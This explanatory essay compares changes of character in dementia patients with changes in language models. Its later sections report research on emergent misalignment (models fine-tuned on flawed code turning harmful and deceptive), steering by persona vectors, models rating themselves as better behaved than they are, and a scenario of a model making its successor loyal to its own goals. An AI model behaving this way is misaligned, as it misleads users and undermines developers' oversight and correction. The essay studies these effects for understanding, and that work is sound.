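Strohminger and Nichols (2015) investigated which changes make a patient seem like a different person. Through online support groups, they found 76 relatives or friends of people with frontotemporal dementia, 114 of people with Alzheimer's disease and 58 of people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. About three quarters were the patient's spouse or partner. They answered four questions about the patient's identity, with these average scores:

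| Question and scale | ALS | Alzheimer's | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you still know who the patient is? (1 = not at all, 5 = completely) | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| Is the patient still the same person underneath? (1 = not at all, 5 = completely) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| How deep are the changes? (0 = superficial, 100 = fundamental) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| Does the patient ever seem like a stranger? (1 = never, 4 = all the time) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |

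Frontotemporal dementia disrupted identity the most and ALS the least. General disability cannot explain this, because the three groups had similar ratings for problems in daily life. Even in frontotemporal dementia, relatives' average rating of whether the patient was the same person underneath was in the middle of the scale, so they did not typically think the old person had gone completely.

Relatives also rated the patient's symptoms and how much the patient had changed on a list of traits. The researchers compared 15 traits closely tied to morality, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, with 15 that were not, such as humour, creativity and sociability. They then used a structural equation model to estimate how strongly each kind of change was associated with the answers about identity, with the others held constant.

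The coefficient for moral traits was .73, so if two relatives differed by one standard deviation in the moral change they reported but reported the same changes in everything else, their answers about identity would typically differ by .73 of a standard deviation. The coefficient for language problems was .15. The coefficients for memory loss (−.03) and non-moral traits (−.005) were not statistically significant. Together, the factors accounted for 65% of the variation in perceived identity.

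Moral change was also the only significant predictor within each type of dementia. In frontotemporal dementia, a measure based on antisocial behaviour, apathy, reduced empathy and disinhibition had a coefficient of .80. In Alzheimer's disease, moral traits had a coefficient of about .5.

The evidence that memory loss makes no difference is weaker. In the main model, the researchers measured memory loss with a single rating, which is less reliable than a score based on 15 traits, and unreliable measurement tends to hide a real association. When they combined five ratings of memory in the Alzheimer's group, the coefficient rose to .28. This was not significant (p = .097), but with only 114 relatives, a moderate effect could easily go undetected. Memory loss might also act through the moral traits, which included trustworthiness and duty. A man who forgets his promises may seem less trustworthy,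 and the effect of his memory loss would then appear in the model as an effect of moral change.

The same person also gave all the ratings at one time. A wife who already feels she lives with a stranger may judge her husband's honesty more harshly, so the results cannot show that moral change causes the feeling.

Other research supports the broad finding. In *She starts to be her old self again*, Harris, Baird and Harris (2023) asked family members to describe patients before and after the illness began, and found that bvFTD seemed to disrupt identity more than Alzheimer's did. In *Are spousal carers' perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship influenced by dementia symptoms?*, Lewis and Riley (2021) surveyed 35 people caring for a spouse or partner. Those who felt they had lost their old relationship tended to report more difficult behaviour and more need for help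 with daily tasks, but not more cognitive decline. The memory questionnaire was unreliable, though, so this study is also weak evidence that memory loss has no effect.

### Changes for better and for worse

Many philosophers have used Gage's story to suggest that a large enough change of character can make someone a different person. If the size of the change is all that matters, a cruel man who becomes kind should seem as different as a kind man who becomes cruel.

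Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, asked 140 people whether a man whose character had changed was still the same person. Half read about a kind railway worker called Phineas who enjoys harming people after an iron spike enters his head. The others read about a cruel Phineas who becomes kind. (No primary source describes the real Gage as cruel.) Participants then read that Art thinks Phineas has changed but is still the same person, while Bart thinks Phineas no longer exists and a different person has taken his place. They chose a number from 1 (strongly agree with Art) to 7 (strongly agree with Bart).

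The average rating was 3.26 when Phineas became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind, so participants were less inclined to see him as the same person after a change for the worse. Tobia calls this the Phineas Gage effect. But the difference was modest, and both averages were below the midpoint of 4, closer to Art's view.

Tobia found a similar effect using an example from Parfit. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals, who will one day inherit large estates, signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he no longer exists. Years later, he asks her to revoke the document. Participants were somewhat more inclined to see the older man as a different person in this version (3.63) than in one where he began as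 an opponent of socialism and later wanted to give the land away (2.85).

Tobia draws no firm conclusion about identity itself. If whether a change is for better or worse is irrelevant to whether someone remains the same person, people's reactions to such stories are unreliable evidence. If it is relevant, theories of identity need to consider value as well as psychological links.

### Whether people mean similarity or identity

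Starmans and Bloom (2018), in *Nothing Personal*, object that many of these experiments fail to separate personal identity from similarity. Someone who says that a cruel Phineas is "a different person" may mean only that he has changed a great deal. People would still expect him to owe his taxes and keep the same passport.

De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, reply that similarity cannot explain the Phineas Gage effect, because Phineas changes by the same amount whether he becomes kinder or crueler. They argue that people believe everyone has a morally good "true self", which seems to emerge when a cruel man becomes kind and to vanish when a kind man becomes cruel. They regard passports and taxes as matters of legal identity, which can stay the same when personal identity does not.

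Starmans and Bloom accept that people believe in a good true self, but think this explains only why an improvement seems a smaller change than a deterioration. They argue that a trait can be the most important thing about someone without being necessary for his existence. They also argue that legal identity partly follows our beliefs about who someone is. If surgeons put Fred's brain into Bob's dead body, we would not let the patient keep Bob's name and legal identity, but we do let a man keep his own when he becomes cruel.

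In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues repeated Tobia's experiment with extra questions to find out what people mean by their answers. The Phineas Gage effect appeared again among the 268 people they analysed, with averages of 3.32 when he changed for the worse and 2.65 when he changed for the better. But when asked how many people the story described, apart from Art, Bart and the doctors, 92.0% answered "one" if Phineas became cruel and 93.1% if he became kind. Most also agreed that the man after the accident had once had the opposite character.

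In a second experiment, 171 people read about Jim, who needed new brain tissue after a car accident. They agreed less that the patient was "still Jim" if he had no memories, and least if he had no moral conscience, though the difference between those two versions was not significant. With each version, about nine in ten again counted one person. These results strongly support Starmans and Bloom, because people who agree with Bart even slightly can hardly mean it literally if they also count only one person.

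Everett and colleagues reasoned that if people really believe someone has been replaced, they should feel less obliged to that person. They asked participants to imagine that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of a stranger and someone close to them, such as a husband or friend. Both patients then lost their memories, lost their moral conscience or stayed psychologically the same, and there was only enough medicine to save one. When the patients had lost their conscience, 23% of participants would save neither, compared with 5% when they had lost their memories and 7% when they had stayed psychologically the same.

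A second study, which asked whom participants would take home and care for, did not produce the same pattern. Ratings of identity were similar in all three versions, and the proportions who would care for neither patient after loss of conscience (32%) and loss of memory (28%) did not differ significantly. The first study's clearer result also has another explanation, because people may refuse to help someone who has become dangerous or indifferent without thinking he is someone else, as a wife may when she leaves a violent husband.

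In *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, the philosopher Joshua Knobe suggests how someone could sincerely say both that the man after the accident is Phineas and that he is not. People may agree that a physics professor who ignores evidence is a scientist in one sense, but not truly a scientist, because she lacks the values central to science. Similarly, the man is obviously Phineas if he wants to withdraw money from Phineas's bank account, but he may no longer embody the values that were central to Phineas. On this account, the wife who says her husband has gone means that he has lost the values that made him who he was to her. She is not merely exaggerating, nor is she mistaken about whether he is the man she married.

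### Deciding for a patient whose values have changed

Deciding whether someone is still the same person does not settle every practical question. Suppose a man who has given to a hospice for 20 years develops bvFTD, loses the capacity to manage his money and wants to send his savings to a stranger who phoned him. Stirland, Ayele and colleagues (2023) note in *Authenticity and brain health* that most legal frameworks for such situations include guidance about honouring the person's previous views. His daughter could therefore refuse to send the money and continue the donations, because that is what he would have wanted.

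This reasoning assumes that he is numerically the same person. If he were not, the daughter would be imposing a former person's wishes on someone new. An advance directive, which states how doctors should treat a person who can no longer decide, would have the same problem. The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"* includes the objection that if directives do not apply when people are "no longer themselves", they never apply.

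His earlier values should not always win just because he is the same person. Stirland and colleagues point to a similar problem in schizophrenia, where treating only the earlier personality as authentic ignores the person's present life. If the man used to despise pop songs but now loves singing along to them, his old opinion is no reason to turn off the radio. The case for following his earlier values is stronger when acting on his new wishes would harm him or others, or when he no longer understands what is at stake.

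### A blackmailer who knew he was breaking the law

Karcher, Hamza and Jantzi (2024), in *Assessing criminal responsibility and recidivism risk*, describe a man in his mid-forties with no criminal record. He had worked for the same Swiss company for over 20 years and was president of a sports club. In 2019 he became irritable and distant, sent his children insulting messages and broke a door. His wife filed for divorce and his employer dismissed him. A month later, he emailed a former business associate demanding several thousand francs and threatening to report the associate to the police for illegal activities. Around the same time, he made sexual advances by email to a woman at his club. Doctors diagnosed him with bvFTD ten months after these events.

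Under Article 19 of the Swiss Criminal Code, a person is not liable if a severe mental disorder made him unable to appreciate that his act was wrong or to act on that appreciation. If the disorder greatly reduced either ability without removing it, a court may give a lighter sentence.

The man could understand that what he did was wrong. He told the forensic experts that he had known his actions were illegal but had put short-term profit ahead of the legal consequences. He also wrote an apology to the first victim and accepted that the complaint was justified. Like some patients with vmPFC damage, he retained his moral and legal knowledge but did not act on it.

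The experts nevertheless concluded that he could not control his behaviour, mainly because his blunted emotions made him indifferent to the risks. They also thought that poor judgment had fixed his attention on immediate gains, and that a loss of social propriety had contributed to the emails to the woman. They therefore considered him not criminally responsible.

The experts' conclusion about his control is less certain than the evidence about what he knew. They first examined him a year after the offences, when he had delusions and trouble with episodic memory, so they had to infer his earlier state. Writing a blackmail demand also takes more planning than grabbing sweets from a shop, and being indifferent to risk is not the same as being unable to resist an impulse. Many healthy criminals also care little about the consequences. Perhaps the best reason to treat this man differently is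 that a disease had taken away the fear and concern that would once have stopped him. A legal system that considered only whether he knew his actions were wrong could have held him responsible.

The case for excusing him does not depend on his having become a different person. His character had changed before he sent the emails, so even if the illness had created a new person, that person would have sent them. Numerical identity would matter more if a court tried a patient for something done before the illness. Locke's theory also separates identity from responsibility to some extent. The man remembered sending the emails, so by Locke's criterion they were his own actions, but Locke also thought that a person must be "capable of a Law". Someone who knows a law but cannot follow it arguably lacks part of that capacity.

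If the experts were right about his lack of control, he deserves little or no blame, but his victims were still entitled to complain and to expect protection. The experts recommended medical supervision, regular activities, a suitable place to live and a guardian to help with his affairs. Two years after the offences, he lived in assisted care and could no longer hold a proper conversation or use a computer, and the experts judged his risk of reoffending to be low.

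## Changing a language model's character while its knowledge stays

Doctors rarely have a good record of what a patient was like before a brain injury or dementia. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is easier to study because researchers can change its character, keep a copy of the original, and give both versions the same tests.

### How a model gets its knowledge and its manner

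A language model learns in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text. It gains most of its knowledge this way, because facts help it predict text such as the next word after "The capital of France is". The text also includes the words of nurses, bullies and salesmen, so the model learns to imitate many characters. Developers then train it on smaller sets of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers politely and helpfully. This second stage, which includes fine-tuning, gives the model its usual manner.

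The roles of the two stages overlap. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) describe a theory in which the second stage mostly selects and refines a character that the model learned to imitate in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports a search for the beginnings of traits in a model that has had no fine-tuning.

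A language model's "character" here means its stable tendencies in behaviour, such as flattering users or admitting uncertainty. A model that writes "I'm so sorry to hear that" therefore has a warm manner whether or not it feels anything.

Tendencies count as a model's character only if they are stable, because almost any model can play a pirate for one conversation. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to be sarcastic, loving or malicious, among other characters, and then told them to drop any role-play and answer naturally. The fine-tuned models usually stayed in character, while models that had been given a character only through a written instruction often went back to behaving like the ordinary helpful assistant.

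### Persona vectors and steering

While a language model processes text, its internal activity consists of a long list of numbers for each word or part of a word at each layer of its network. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in this activity that correspond to character traits.

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) used the method on a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. For empathy, they had another language model write five pairs of opposite instructions, such as to respond "with deep understanding" or "with detachment". Llama then answered 40 questions under each of the ten instructions, giving 400 answers. One question asked how to support a friend who had just lost a job.

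A third model rated the empathy in each answer from 0 to 100. The researchers kept an answer to an empathic instruction only if it scored above 50, and an answer to a detached instruction only if it scored below 50. They averaged the internal activity over each answer and then over each group of answers, and subtracted one group's average from the other's:

persona vector = mean activity with the trait − mean activity without it

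To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of this vector, α, to its activity at one layer while it runs:

steered activity = original activity + α × persona vector

Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers. If the empathic answers average (4, 1) and the detached answers average (1, 3), the persona vector is (3, −2). Now suppose the activity during a new answer is (2, 2). The table shows what steering does to it:

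| α | Added to the activity | Result | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1.5, −1) | (3.5, 1) | Close to the empathic average |
| −0.5 | (−1.5, 1) | (0.5, 3) | Close to the detached average |
| 5 | (15, −10) | (17, −8) | Far from both averages, so the text may become garbled |

Steering doesn't change the model's parameters, so the original character returns as soon as the steering stops. The vector also captures anything else that differs between the two groups of answers. If the empathic answers were longer, for example, steering towards empathy might make the model's answers longer too.

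### Which traits shift easily

Early studies of persona vectors covered only a few traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits in two models. A judge model scored each trait from 0 to 100, first without steering and then at the strongest steering setting. The researchers called a trait "natural" if its score started at 70 or more and rose by no more than 10 points, and "steerable" if its score started below 70 and rose by at least 10.

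| Kind of trait | Number | Qwen3-8B: steerable | Qwen3-8B: natural | gpt-oss-20b: steerable | gpt-oss-20b: natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour as a therapist | 17 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| General personality and style | 19 | 16 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Behaviour as a primary school teacher | 8 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Approach to tasks | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

In the few remaining cases, steering had little effect or the researchers could not obtain a usable vector. Exaggeration rose more than any other trait in both models. Flattery, rudeness and making things up were also easy to increase. Empathy, patience and resourcefulness barely changed.

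Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mostly amplifies departures from the behaviour developers trained into the model. Their scoring partly guarantees this result, because a trait that starts at 92 out of 100 can rise by only eight points. They also did not systematically steer traits downwards, so their audit cannot show how easily steering would remove empathy, the change most relevant to a comparison with frontotemporal dementia.

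Traits can also interfere with each other. The researchers steered Qwen3-8B towards two general traits at once, testing all 171 possible pairs. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, and one dominated in 67. In the other 40, both became much weaker than when the researchers steered each alone, and both traits in each of these pairs were steerable.

### Knowledge under steering

MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many school and professional subjects, is the usual measure of a model's knowledge. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that the MMLU scores of two small models stayed close to their original level while researchers steered the models' personalities. Scores on a set of science questions varied slightly more, depending on the trait.

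*PERSONA* (2026) also reports stable MMLU scores, but its method sets the steering strength separately for each question, and on MMLU the strength was close to zero. The scores therefore mostly measure the unsteered model.

Stronger steering does lower scores, a finding that Maiya and colleagues cite from Chen's original work and another study. When they steered a model too strongly towards sarcasm and asked it about vaccines, it produced capital letters and strings of dozens of hyphenated words. Steering can therefore change a model's manner and leave its knowledge largely usable, but only if the steering is moderate.

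### Knowledge after training in a new character

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it could do more lasting damage to knowledge. Maiya and colleagues first described each character in about ten first-person statements, such as one about being willing to tease the user gently. A larger model answered questions in that character, and the researchers trained a smaller model to prefer those answers to its own. The smaller model then wrote thousands of reflections on its character and conversations with itself, which they also used to train it.

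They tested three of the characters on MMLU. One put human flourishing first, one was loving, and one hid malice behind apparently helpful advice.

| Model | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4% | 64.1% | 65.3% | 53.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.1% | 74.2% | 74.4% | 73.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.6% | 59.5% | 59.2% | 56.8% |

Each score has a standard error of more than three points, so the two benevolent characters had no clear effect on knowledge. The malicious Llama model lost 13.5 points, but it had not necessarily lost the facts. Its training examples included subtly wrong answers, so it may have learned to give wrong answers even where it retained the facts.

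The malicious Qwen model's MMLU score fell by only 0.6 points, but its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 35.6%. The model seems to have kept most of its general knowledge but become much more likely to favour falsehoods. Its malicious character cannot explain the whole fall, though, because the two benevolent versions of Qwen also lost about seven points on TruthfulQA.

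### Warm models that make more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher rewrote the chatbots' replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style with the same content, then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations (*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, 2025). *Nature* published the study in April 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026).

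The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on questions about medicine, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points after adjusting for differences between models and tests, and it rose to 11.9 points when the user said they were sad. But the warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and a test of school mathematics, except for one small model that scored 8.6 points lower on MMLU.

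These results suggest that a model can keep its knowledge but use it less reliably. Similarly, some patients with vmPFC damage do well on formal tests but badly in everyday life. However, the MMLU scores do not prove that the model kept every fact, because recognising an answer among several options is easier than producing one.

Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the errors to warmth itself. They trained two of the larger models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style, and the change in error rates ranged from a rise of three points to a fall of 13.

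Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that the study needed a version with no change of tone. They built a larger set of similar conversations and trained three models on either the original replies or warm ones. These were the scores on trivia questions:

| Model | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
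|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 64% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54% | 49% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49% | 35% | 44% |

All three models got worse even without a change in tone. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to training on casual conversations that are unlike the test questions. Their results partly support this, but Llama and Qwen each lost another four points with warm replies, so warmth may also do some harm. In a further experiment, they used 4,803 examples closer to the tests, and the warm version of Llama kept its full trivia score.

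The two teams used different models in their control experiments with cold and original replies, so the results do not directly contradict each other. But Shi's results show that a fall in knowledge after character training may come from the training material rather than the new character.

### Emergent misalignment

Models can also change character when nobody intends it. In 2025, Jan Betley and other researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means behaving against human values or the developers' intentions.

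The persona theory offers an explanation. Someone who secretly plants flaws in a client's program is probably malicious in other ways, so training a model on such code may strengthen a malicious character that it learned to imitate in pretraining. Steering experiments described in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) provide some support, because adding the relevant persona vector makes a model misaligned and subtracting it suppresses the misalignment.

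If general damage to the model caused the harmful answers, the model should also lose knowledge. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested this in eight models. They fine-tuned each on 13 sets of bad examples, including flawed code and wrong advice on law, medicine and careers. They then measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, on subjects outside the training examples.

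They expressed each change as a share of the room for it to get worse:

shift = (new rate − old rate) ÷ (1 − old rate)

If a model deceived users in 20% of answers before training and 60% after, the shift is 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. The table gives each model's average shift. The "ability" column averages changes on science questions, school mathematics and instruction following.

| Model | Shift in misbehaviour | Ability (percentage points) | Coherent answers (percentage points) |
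|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Llama-3.3-70B and three of the middle-ranking models changed their behaviour considerably with little or no loss of ability. Ministral lost enough ability that general damage may explain part of its change in behaviour. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, perhaps because the fine-tuning method could not reach some parts of its unusual network.

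Of these tests, the science questions come closest to measuring factual knowledge. Training on flawed code lowered the average score on them by only 0.4 points, but training on wrong legal advice lowered it by 10.6, so some kinds of bad training reduce knowledge much more than others.

Domingues and colleagues also trained models on good answers, in nearly every case to the same questions. Misbehaviour barely changed in these models, shifting by an average of −0.02, compared with 0.23 after training on bad answers. Ability differed by only 1.5 points between the two sets of models. The content of the bad answers must therefore have caused most of the change.

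Character and ability are probably less separate than these figures suggest. Most of the models gave many more confused answers after training, and the researchers excluded these when they measured misbehaviour. False factual answers, which they counted as a kind of misbehaviour, also became more common. As with the warm models, good scores on a multiple-choice test did not guarantee accurate answers in free text.

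Further training can partly reverse the change. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions. Its average harmfulness, scored from 0 to 1 on the worst of ten replies to each prompt, reached 0.80. Training it on the correct answers then lowered the average to 0.18. Two smaller versions recovered less.

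### Whether a changed model describes itself correctly

People with bvFTD often describe themselves as they were before the illness. A model whose character has changed could likewise describe its original character, and researchers can check this by comparing what it says about itself with both its present behaviour and the original model's.

In the study by Vaugrante and colleagues, the models' self-descriptions tracked changes in their behaviour fairly well. The researchers asked the models in several ways whether they were, for example, good or evil, and harmless or harmful, and scored the answers from 0 (favourable) to 1 (unfavourable). The original models scored close to 0. The average rose to 0.62 after training on wrong trivia and fell to 0.14 after retraining on correct answers. Across 15 versions of the models, self-ratings and harmful behaviour correlated at .79. But after retraining,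 the smaller versions' self-ratings improved more than their conduct, so they described themselves as better than they were.

Weckauff and colleagues made six misaligned versions of one model, Qwen 2.5 32B. Each version read a description of a well-behaved AI system and a description of a misaligned one, then chose which it thought it resembled more. They found that the accuracy of this choice depended on what had caused the misalignment.

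| Training examples | Prompts with a harmful reply in ten attempts | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice on finance, medicine or extreme sports | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Flawed code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The versions trained on code, security and legal advice look rather like patients who behave unkindly and call themselves kind. In another test, the researchers showed each version one of its own replies next to an alternative and asked which it was more likely to write. The version trained on flawed code picked its own reply 97% of the time when that reply was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was very harmful.

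However, the self-descriptions of these three versions had changed somewhat. On a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), they rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41, while the original model rated itself 0.04.

Even the versions that describe themselves accurately may lack self-knowledge. A model that has learned to write as a malicious character will also call itself malicious, because such a character would say so, even if the model has detected nothing about its own behaviour. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that the patterns of internal activity for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were almost unrelated. If that is right, training can change one and leave the other mostly unchanged.

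A larger problem with the comparison to patients is that ordinary models also describe themselves badly. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that only about 24% of the links between models' self-reported traits and their behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction expected in people, barely above the 50% expected by chance. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared nine models' self-ratings with ratings by human judges, whose role was much like that of a patient's relatives. The two sets of ratings agreed only on how wordy the models were.

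In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own conduct, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer if a user objected. The correlation between these predictions and what the models did was only .04. It rose to .24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did about as well (.28). The largest models were no better at identifying their own tendencies. Models also predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

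Healthy people in the dementia studies rated their own concern for others about as highly as their relatives rated it, so the patients' errors in rating themselves were a sign that something had gone wrong. A misaligned model that calls itself well behaved, however, may just be giving the answer that most models give.

Blandfort and Pawar found one case that resembles an outdated self-image. They trained models on records of their own behaviour, which improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour. As a result, the models partly described what they had been like before the training. The cause was different from anything in dementia, because the models had learned the old description from the training records.

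A better test would start with a model that has an unusual character and describes it correctly. Researchers could fine-tune a sarcastic model to be gentle, using no examples of self-description, and then ask what it is like. If it still called itself sarcastic, its self-description would be out of date, as many patients' self-descriptions seem to be. If it called itself helpful and honest, it would probably be repeating a stock description of an AI assistant.

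## Removing a language model's knowledge, and where knowledge and character overlap

Changing a model's character can leave most of its tested knowledge in place. A double dissociation would also require a model that loses knowledge but keeps its character. Developers can remove knowledge through unlearning, which trains an existing model to stop producing particular information, or through data filtering, which removes the relevant text before training so the model never learns it.

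### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

The simplest kind of unlearning reverses ordinary training, making the model less likely to give the right answer to a question. This can damage other abilities because a fact has no single location in a model, so many methods also train the model on material it should keep.

*Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) notes that unlearning can change how a model retrieves knowledge without erasing it. A reworded question may then bring the answer back. Memory tests in dementia have the same problem, since a patient who cannot recall "herring" may say it as soon as he hears "fish". In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) found that the reported success of unlearning depends partly on how researchers test whether the knowledge can be recovered.

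Filtering seems to remove knowledge more thoroughly. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and the others learned from similar text without most of the biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. A program searched every document for terms such as "pathogen". In the strictest version, the researchers discarded every document with at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training text. In a milder version, a small model reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and discarded only those that looked dangerous.

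The usual multiple-choice test of this kind of biology can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version that never presented the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. These models showed no overall loss on tests of common sense, reading and 53 subjects outside biology.

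The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that forbidden subjects no longer produce their usual internal activity. At first, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. But further training on general text unrelated to biology quickly undid it, while the filtered models' scores stayed low. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on the kind of biology that had been filtered out.

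However, when O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models could use it. A filtered model is therefore more like someone who never studied biology than a patient who has lost their knowledge of it. Circuit breaking made models worse at answering even when they were given the passage, so it interferes with using information as well as recalling it.

### Character after the loss of knowledge

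O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge and general ability rather than character. Their models had not been trained to act as chatbots, so they hardly had a stable character to measure.

The researchers suggest a reason why filtering might spare character. A precise fact about a virus appears in few documents, so removing those documents removes the fact. Rudeness requires no precise knowledge, so a model can learn it from almost any text. In two earlier studies they discuss, filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models safer, and sometimes made them easier to trick into misbehaving. If this explanation is right, we can predict that a model that has never read about dangerous viruses should be as polite as any other.

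Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, measured character after filtering. They removed most text about AI, roughly 9% of the main training data, and compared the resulting model with one trained on unfiltered text. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model had to choose whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own.

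The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On a second set of questions, based on textbooks, the figures were 40% and 22%. After both models received the same further training as assistants, their average scores on seven tests of ability were almost equal, at 0.49 for the unfiltered model and 0.48 for the filtered one.

Removing this text therefore changed the model's choices and barely affected its general ability. But the text included descriptions of how AI systems behave, which a model is likely to draw on when it answers as an AI system. The case resembles that of a man with right temporal disease who stops comforting his wife because he no longer knows what her tears mean. It does not show how losing knowledge of biology or history would affect a model's character.

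On a personality questionnaire, the two models differed little on broad traits such as extraversion and agreeableness, but the filtered model scored worse on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. Tice and colleagues think it had learned little about how an AI system should behave, so its answers moved closer to random guessing. Guessing cannot explain the improvement in the scenarios, because guessing would have led to the misaligned action half the time. The researchers could train each version only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

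Adding text worked much better than removing it. When invented documents in which AI systems behaved well made up about 1% of the training text, the rate of misaligned choices fell to 9%.

Unlearning can also affect a model's character unintentionally. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that after models were trained to stop refusing harmful requests in one subject, some also behaved worse in others. The effect spread more between subjects whose concepts the model represented similarly. Training on examples from the affected subjects largely reversed the effect. The training removed a habit rather than a fact, but the result is a reason to check a model's character after any kind of unlearning.

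None of these studies removed ordinary facts from a model and measured its character before and after. That part of the comparison is empty.

### Unlearning a character

Researchers have also tried to make models unlearn a character. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, wanted models to stay polite even when told to be rude. In principle, such a model could still explain what rudeness is, much as EVR could explain how to handle social situations.

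Standard unlearning methods did this badly. One made a small Llama model much less likely to reproduce its original rude answers, but the model's score for forgetting rudeness rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 out of 100 because it wrote new rude answers instead. Another method seemed to raise the score to 73.7, but only 19 of the 250 replies were clear enough to judge because the model had mostly stopped making sense.

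Li and colleagues then trained the model to reduce its activity along a persona vector for rudeness and otherwise to match its activity before a polite answer to the same question. This raised the forgetting score to 100 and kept the replies coherent.

Although the researchers were trying to change only the models' character, general ability usually fell too. In the main comparison of three models and four unwanted characters, the change in ability ranged from a gain of 0.3 points to a loss of 5.7, with an average loss of about 3.3. The measure combines tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and following instructions, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that the model lost facts.

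### Characters that form early

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* reports that a model's character begins to form almost as soon as pretraining starts. Character might be easy to separate from knowledge if it formed only after the model had acquired its knowledge. The researchers examined 17 saved stages of one model, OLMo-3-7B, and could extract working persona vectors within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Malice soon reached its full effect, while humour had barely emerged by the end. The method works only once a model can write coherent text, so the vectors may exist even earlier.

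The early vectors could still steer the finished assistant, although their similarity to the final ones was only about 0.3, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in direction. Later training had weakened the model's expression of some traits but had not replaced the directions. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave broadly similar results.

A model therefore learns facts and characters from the same text over the same period. This makes it plausible that knowledge and character overlap in the model but does not prove it, since a child may learn to walk and talk in the same year even though these are separate skills.

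### Truth that depends on the role

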